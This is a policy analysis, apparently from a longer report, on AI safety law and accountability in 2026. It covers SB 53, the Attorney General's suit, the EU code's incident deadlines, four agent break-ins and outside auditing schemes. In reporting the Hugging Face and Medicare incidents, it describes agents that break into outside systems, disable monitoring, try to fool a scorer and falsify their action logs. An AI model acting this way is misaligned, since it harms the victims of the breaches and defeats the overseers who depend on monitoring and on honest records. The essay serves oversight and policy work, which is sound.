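OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards under its own reading.

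OpenAI came close to conceding that it lacked safeguards against the risks of internal use. It was monitoring its staff's use of Codex models only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a full report on such safeguards. The complaint therefore depends mostly on whether the requirement applied at all.

The ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of falsely claiming to follow its framework than against a charge of failing to follow it. If the Attorney General brought the first charge, OpenAI could reply that it had made the claim in good faith and on a reasonable reading. The act has no such exception for the second, so a court would have to decide what the clause meant.

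The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By December 2026, it had not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Whether the law rewards vagueness

SB 53 penalises a developer for departing from its safety framework but hardly for writing a weak one, so each precise promise gives the developer another way to break the law. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards" for High models, the Midas Project would have had no clause to cite. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the act's low standard as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

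OpenAI's next step shows how a company can reduce this exposure. On 28 May 2026, it published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). The second tier for cyber risk uses much the same words as the High level in the Preparedness Framework, but the new framework omits the disputed requirement and does not tie any tier to a particular safeguard. OpenAI instead promises to apply "appropriate safety mitigations", and it describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. If OpenAI released a similar model under this framework without misalignment safeguards, critics would find it much harder to point to a breach.

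The same document serves as the public summary of the longer safety framework that OpenAI has to give the EU's AI Office. Summaries leave things out, so the general wording doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid liability. But California has to enforce this summary, while the AI Office receives the full framework.

Some parts of the act discourage vague frameworks. A framework that didn't describe the developer's thresholds at all would not comply. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to further its purposes, so a judge might interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it. The Preparedness Framework still has some legal weight, because OpenAI may not make materially false statements in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI claimed to follow that framework while ignoring it, the Attorney General could sue over the claim.

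The fines are too small to give a large company much reason to weaken its framework. The risk of bad publicity and years of litigation discourages precise promises more than the fines do, although a vague framework can also bring bad publicity, as happened when SaferAI gave low scores. On balance, the act probably rewards vagueness, at least a little. The Legislature could reduce that reward without setting limits itself by requiring developers to name, for each threshold, a test, the result that counts as crossing it and how they will respond.

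### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Around the start of October, he served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta's office had already been building its expertise in February through an AI oversight and accountability programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which relays a Reuters interview.

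On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also mentions the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

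The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) does not mention SB 53 among the claims. The older laws used in the suit have advantages for Attorney General Rob Bonta. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. Under the older laws, he also doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its safety framework, so vague wording in the framework protects the company less. SB 53 expressly leaves such laws in place, but it gives way to federal law, and President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

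Bonta complains that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. Yet some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's publications. In October, for example, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta's use of such reports supports the experts' view that disclosure can lead to accountability, but it also gives developers a reason to publish less.

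## How the agent incidents of 2026 were reported

California's suit against OpenAI followed a break-in by the company's own models. OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible until a week after the break-in ended. It was one of at least four cases in 2026 in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got into the systems of outside organisations. Two of the cases involved OpenAI, one Anthropic and one Google. The developers largely decided for themselves when to tell anyone. All three companies have signed the EU code, and its deadlines for reporting serious incidents are a useful yardstick even for cases that the code may not have covered.

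### Monitoring after release

Under Measure 3.5 of the code, a signatory that has placed a model on the market must keep gathering information about whether the model's risks are still acceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. Samwald and colleagues list 11 methods for the signatory to consider, such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums for patterns of use, and checking reasoning that the model does not show to users. If the signatory runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too.

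The signatory must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable marketed models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. As with other duties in the code, it doesn't have to provide this access for a model that is similarly safe to an older one.

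Monitoring under Measure 3.5 begins only when a model goes on the market. The OpenAI agents that caused the 2026 incidents were working inside the company, mostly on unreleased research models, so this monitoring would have done little to detect them.

### Deadlines for reporting

Under Commitment 9, a signatory must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

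| Harm to which the model contributed | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

The reporting period starts when the signatory knows, or thinks it reasonably likely, that its model was involved. A death has a longer deadline than a cyber breach, presumably because a breach may still be spreading and the cause of a death can take time to establish.

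The initial report covers seven subjects, including the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory must record in the report anything it doesn't know yet. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns the signatory has noticed. The signatory has some control over the deadline for the final report, since an incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures.

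The code does not require signatories to tell the victims of an incident. A signatory could report a break-in at a foreign hospital to the AI Office on time without telling the hospital.

### Which events count

The code relies on the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list omits cybersecurity breaches, although the code sets a deadline for reporting them. The code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority.

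A company could therefore argue that a break-in counts only if it also causes one of the listed harms. The AI Office could reply that the five-day deadline would then have little purpose, since serious damage to property already has a deadline of 15 days. The Office's reading makes better sense of the code, but the breach must still be serious. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, would probably qualify because the agents gained extensive access to its systems and took private code. The Medicare breach is less likely to qualify, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records, and the Australian prime minister later described the incident as minor.

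An event that falls short of the definition may still be a near miss, which the code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own. The signatory must consider it when identifying risks, update its Model Report if the near miss materially undermines the case for the model's safety, and reassess its framework if the near miss suggests that a risk is unacceptable. The Model Report update should follow "within a reasonable amount of time". The classification of a break-in can therefore determine whether the AI Office learns of it within five days, months later or not at all.

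It is also unclear whether Commitment 9 covers tests of unreleased models. The wording suggests it does. Signatories must track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, according to the preamble. The glossary also generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, so a company could hardly exclude an incident just because it had switched off the safeguards for a test. But if the Act's research exemption covers such tests, as some lawyers argue, the Commission could not fine a company for failing to report incidents that occur in them.

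OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to a research prototype that it never intended to release, but the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since offered to customers.

### Four incidents and their dates

All dates are in 2026:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | First known notice to a victim or authority | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
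| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to Services Australia | By 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Unclear | By 30 July, to the European Commission | 30 July, by Anthropic |
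| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, by the press and then by Google |

Only Anthropic made its incidents public before a victim or the press did. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack three days after it ended. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual internal activity. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the next day staff linked this activity to the attack and immediately told Hugging Face.

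By the code's standard, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack quickly. If it became aware of its models' role on 20 July, an initial report would have been due by 25 July. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to a Reuters report quoted by Financial Express. For OpenAI, that means by 21 July. However, a private briefing may not have covered all seven subjects, and at the end of July one official was still expecting more information from both companies.

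The Medicare case went much worse. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, early on 19 June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the prime minister's date of 18 June, which is probably the same moment in American time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September. The total delay was

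*54 days to discover the breach + 29 days to report it = 83 days*

The second figure is a minimum, since OpenAI may have known before 12 August. A five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, which would make the notice at least 24 days late. During those weeks OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack and released GPT-6 Astra. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

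OpenAI sent the notice to an email address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw it almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before it reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. The government then had its own reasons to control the timing of the announcement, and some staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the government had made the breach public. OpenAI is therefore responsible for most of the 97-day delay between the breach and that report, but not for the last two weeks.

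The delays at Anthropic and Google are harder to judge because the code's deadline depends on when each company discovered what its models had done. Anthropic announced its incidents on 30 July, between 91 and 120 days after the first one in April. It would have met the deadline if it found the breaches in the last days of July and informed the Commission before its announcement. Google confirmed its May incidents in September, between 93 and 152 days after they occurred. It did so only after a press report, so it is unclear when it would otherwise have disclosed them.

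### When a company should have known

Because the deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that monitors its agents poorly can meet the deadline long after the incident occurred. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach within five days of recording it, 59 days would still have passed since the break-in. To solve this, companies have to detect incidents sooner. Starting the deadline at the incident itself would not solve it, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

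OpenAI had several chances to notice a problem before the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent gain internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an agent test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over a service on OpenAI's research network, and they shut it down. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later, after adding protections, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within the week.

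Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed the warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Under the code, these earlier events would probably have been near misses, and OpenAI would not have had to report any of them by a fixed date. That is unfortunate, because with earlier reports the AI Office could have asked about containment before the agents reached another company. According to the preamble, companies need to track relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they become aware of the incident. Commitment 9 therefore requires appropriate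 processes for tracking incidents throughout a model's life. The AI Office could use that requirement to question a company that discovers its incidents only in retrospect, although the requirement sets no standard for how soon a company should discover them.

The four dates in the table also depend on what the companies have looked for. On 28 July OpenAI said that it had not found any other activity as severe or as extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. It mentioned four accounts at other services that its agents had used in that attack, and a few more from other tests. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The July statement may well have been accurate at the time, but a reader would have thought such incidents were much rarer than the October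 figure suggests.

### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the Hugging Face attack. Their review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

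The reviewers also reached a different conclusion about the motive. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. According to the review, the agents could already produce the answers by then and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

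This disagreement matters in practice. If the agents were trying to get the answers, a company might respond by guarding the answers better, but if they were trying to deceive the scorer, they might also try to deceive other checks on their behaviour. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. A regulator investigating an incident would rely on such records and on the company's root-cause analysis.

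The reviewers read the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, so their view of the motive deserves considerable weight. But the transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The reviewers were unusually frank about the terms of their work. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and accepted no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from the text. The reviewers state that, apart from redactions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

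OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the reviewers pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. This was good cooperation, but OpenAI could have refused. External evaluators working under Measure 3.5 would have firmer protection if a company wanted to withhold their findings, but the measure covers models on the market rather than investigations of incidents.

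The review was limited more by its scope than by the redactions. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into its own infrastructure, its investigation and its planned remedies. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not tasked with checking its claims. They could explain why agents joined the attack, but not why staff let a test continue after the June alert. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI for information about the company's conduct. OpenAI's report says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's lawyers. In Bovens's terms, the developer is the actor that has to explain its conduct, but the independent review mostly covered its models.

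Hugging Face provided another check by publishing its own post-mortem in July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it more technical than OpenAI's report and noted that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions could help outsiders judge how far the company's test design had encouraged the behaviour.

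The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. Its proposal would also cover near misses. But unless a law required the logs, each company would still decide what to record and which researchers to invite.

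### The inquiries that followed

The Medicare breach led to a public hearing in Sydney on 6 October before a parliamentary committee on AI. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted at the hearing that the company's response was not good enough and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

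Kwon's explanation is understandable, since an early report can be wrong, but the EU code already deals with this by letting a company report a reasonable suspicion and list what it doesn't know. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites in Australia. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company knew of no such incidents involving its own models.

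The committee could question and embarrass OpenAI, but it could not point to a reporting rule that the company had broken. Both developers acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report in The Standard. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for the breach.

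In the United States, California's Attorney General went further, investigating the Hugging Face attack in September and suing in November. The state's incident-reporting requirement would have been of little use to him, since it mostly applies after someone has been harmed.

The European Commission moved more slowly. When OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it in July, it could not yet compel them to answer. It later formally questioned both companies about the breaches, but had not announced proceedings against either by December.

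Australia now plans to change its law. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach and said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date.

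The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public can't see how it judged OpenAI or the agencies involved. Services Australia, whose staff had taken more than a day to notice OpenAI's email, helped conduct the review.

The planned law could nevertheless be stronger than the EU code in some respects. The recommendation covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and could include near misses of the kind OpenAI recorded in June. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that developers would also have to disclose incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation of their models and maintain security controls during development. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, and the government is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system.

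Companies that report promptly would probably receive some protection from penalties. This could encourage them to disclose breaches that a victim would never find. Services Australia, for example, might never have found OpenAI's. Too much protection, however, would let a developer escape responsibility for careless testing just by reporting the breach quickly. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not yet said how many days companies will have to report.

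## Outside auditors in the White House accord and in state law

METR and Redwood Research could examine the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI invited them, and they worked on OpenAI's terms. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump, each promising to make outside auditing a regular part of its work. The agreement lets the companies decide most of what determines how strict these audits are.

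### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

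The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems;
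- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it would apply to unreleased models like the ones behind OpenAI's incidents. But none of the four layers includes a threshold at which a company must stop.

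The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Even without such a law, a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might face legal risk. In its suit against OpenAI, California already claims that some of the company's safety promises are deceptive.

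### What has happened since

When the accord was signed, Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Its main task is to keep America ahead in AI, so the officials who follow up the accord also have a reason not to slow the companies down.

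These officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, gives the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls |
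| 31 January 2027 | To "aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance with the accord |

The dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards it would presumably use. A company might sensibly want an auditor's advice while writing those standards, yet an auditor that helps design the controls will later be judging its own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, would have auditing firms keep such advice strictly separate from their audits.

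### The accord's auditor

Each company appoints its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes neither a single testing method nor a common auditor chosen by the government. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

The company will presumably pay as well, since the White House speaks of hiring. Brundage and colleagues recommend that payment never depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a harsh report to cost it the next contract. In other industries, rules on independence often treat a client as a threat once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI has so few leading developers that this would be hard to satisfy. If one firm audited all six signatories for equal fees and had no other clients, each would provide

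*1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17%*

of its income. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%, and more than ten to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. They would prefer a way of paying auditors that doesn't run through the audited company, and wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

The accord sets no minimum for what an auditor must be allowed to see. A company could comply by giving its auditor free access to its building, or just a password and a folder of policies.

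The auditor judges whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company intends its monitoring software to check one in 100 of its agents' runs, and the software does so, the auditor can report that it works. The auditor may also comment on whether one in 100 is enough, but does not have to.

The auditor reports to the board committee. In Bovens's terms the board is a real forum, because it can question executives, demand changes and dismiss people. But it is part of the company, and its members may weigh a delayed release differently from people who would bear the risk. The text includes no commitment to report to the government or the public, so if an auditor found serious faults and the committee did little about them, outsiders might not find out.

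### Evaluators under the EU code

The EU code also requires outside testers, but their job is narrower. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The signatory chooses the evaluators, who must be qualified for the risk in question and must not depend on the signatory financially or managerially. A fee for a single test would hardly count as dependence, but a firm that got most of its income from one developer should fail the condition.

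Signatories are exempt from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when a model is similarly safe to an older one. The second is when the signatory has searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its safety margin. The second exemption is reasonable while experts are scarce, but a developer can make it easier to qualify for by offering evaluators unattractive terms. The AI Office would at least see the developer's justification in the Model Report.

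The main advantage over the accord is that the evaluators' reports, where available, go to the AI Office, which can then question the company. But the evaluators only measure what a model can do. They don't check whether the company follows its framework or whether its limits are sensible, which leaves that work to the Office's small staff.

### Audits required by states

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. The most important difference from the accord is that the audits are a legal duty, which a developer can't abandon at will. But the conflict of interest is the same if the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and making audits compulsory does little for the public if only the company reads them.

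Brundage and colleagues suggest annual or twice-yearly reviews for matters that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture and its procedures for approving releases. They want separate reviews for new models and serious incidents, because a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor who visited only each January, for example, would have missed OpenAI's entire move from High to Critical in cybersecurity in 2026.

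Two California proposals concern auditors. AB 1405 would create a public register and require AI auditors to enrol. Customers and officials could then see who is in the business, though registration wouldn't guarantee competence. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme's value would depend on how readily the state withdrew its approval of certifiers.

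### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn things that occasional visitors can't. METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI only after the attack. Evaluators already working there in June might have heard the on-call team decide to let a test continue, and could have objected.

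The auditors might not have been allowed into that conversation, because the pledge is voluntary and the host company can choose its auditors, limit what they see and dismiss them. Auditors who share an office with a development team for a year may also come to see its problems as the team does. Financial auditing addresses this risk partly by requiring waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI. But they acknowledge that the field is so small that long waiting periods could exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. As a compromise, they would let recent employees of an AI company take on narrow technical tasks while someone else leads the audit.

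### How much an audit can establish

"Audited" can describe anything from a three-week test to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would tell readers how far to trust the result:

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
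| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; unredacted safety arguments; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
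| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The first two levels differ mostly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and might conclude that it found no evidence in three weeks that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that customers use the same model it examined, and reads the records to see whether the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor begins to seriously allow for the possibility that the company is trying to deceive it, and funding for the audit must come from outside the company.

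Higher levels also cover more of the company. An accurate audit of one product can still give a wrong picture of the firm, for example because the most dangerous model is an internal one that the auditor never saw. A favourable audit of OpenAI's public products in early July 2026 would have revealed little about the research prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The proposal lists other ways an audit can mislead: a company may loosen a filter after the audit, a model that is safe alone may become unsafe once it has tools, and a company may defend its public service well but its model weights poorly.

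Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 was achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. Their cost figures are also loose estimates, but even if AAL-2 cost several times as much as they expect, the expense would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The tighter constraints are a shortage of people to do the audits and companies' reluctance to open their records.

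Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would be natural candidates for the work it recommends. This is a reason to be cautious about its claim that a private auditing industry is needed, but much less of a reason to doubt its description of what each kind of access can reveal.

The accord does not specify which level its auditors should reach. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December and convenes its board committee on 31 January leaves 31 days for the work, which is only enough for a quick AAL-1 audit. Later audits could go deeper if the company wanted.

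### Following a framework and judging it

A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what its framework promised. Deciding whether the framework promised enough is a separate judgement of adequacy. In the earlier invented example, developer B's model scored 62 against a limit of 80. A compliance auditor would pass B after confirming that B ran the test properly, that the score was 62 and that B applied its safety margin. The same auditor would pass B if the limit were 95, because only someone allowed to judge adequacy can assess whether the limit is too high.

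Compliance audits are still worth having. In the dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders had to rely on a table and a system card. An auditor with access to internal records could have checked how OpenAI had understood the clause before the dispute and how it had established that the model lacked long-range autonomy. An audit might also have caught the problem before the release. But a company with a vague framework can pass such an audit more easily than one with a precise framework, and SB 53 has the same weakness.

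Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, with regulations and with the best practice in the industry. They concede that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough yet. Best practice is a poor substitute for such criteria when auditors judge limits, because all the developers may be equally lenient.

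Private auditing firms have expertise in testing models, but it is also fair to object that nobody has chosen them to decide how much danger the public should accept. In response, Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to supervise the auditors of listed companies after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The AI version would be a non-profit that wrote auditing standards, inspected auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. If those standards covered thresholds, a public authority would have some control over how high the thresholds could be.

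Even before such a body exists, an auditor could report that B chose a limit of 80 without evidence that a model scoring 79 was safe, that B had raised the limit two weeks before the release, or that A used 50 for a similar product. The decision would remain B's, but a regulator or board member who read the report would know what to ask. The accord's wording does not require anyone to write such a report.

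### Access that depends on consent

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. It had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times.

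Anthropic's public explanation was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The company added in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ* reports. This explains who could use the model better than who could test it, since pre-release tests happen before customers have access. Anthropic could argue that Britain had less need to test a model that nobody there could use, although a model that is good at cyberattacks can cause harm abroad from anywhere.

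Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The request probably explains the decision on Mythos 5.1 as well, but Anthropic declined to comment on the report. If it does, Anthropic may have had little practical choice, because in June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from two of the company's models.

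Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI's system card for Astra included a finding from those tests. The public has no comparable pre-release result from the institute for Mythos 5.1.

The institute tests models before release only if the developer agrees, and it had no right to insist. It is well funded and has tested models for years, so it did not lack money or skill. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, but only under a law that covers models on the EU market, and Anthropic had offered this model only in the United States.

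## How older codes fared in chemicals, nuclear power and online platforms

It is too early to tell whether outside auditors will make AI developers safer, but the American chemical industry has already tried something similar. It wrote its own safety code in the late 1980s and required outside certification from 2005. US nuclear operators and the large online platforms also have codes old enough to judge by their results. The nuclear code seems to have worked much better than the other two.

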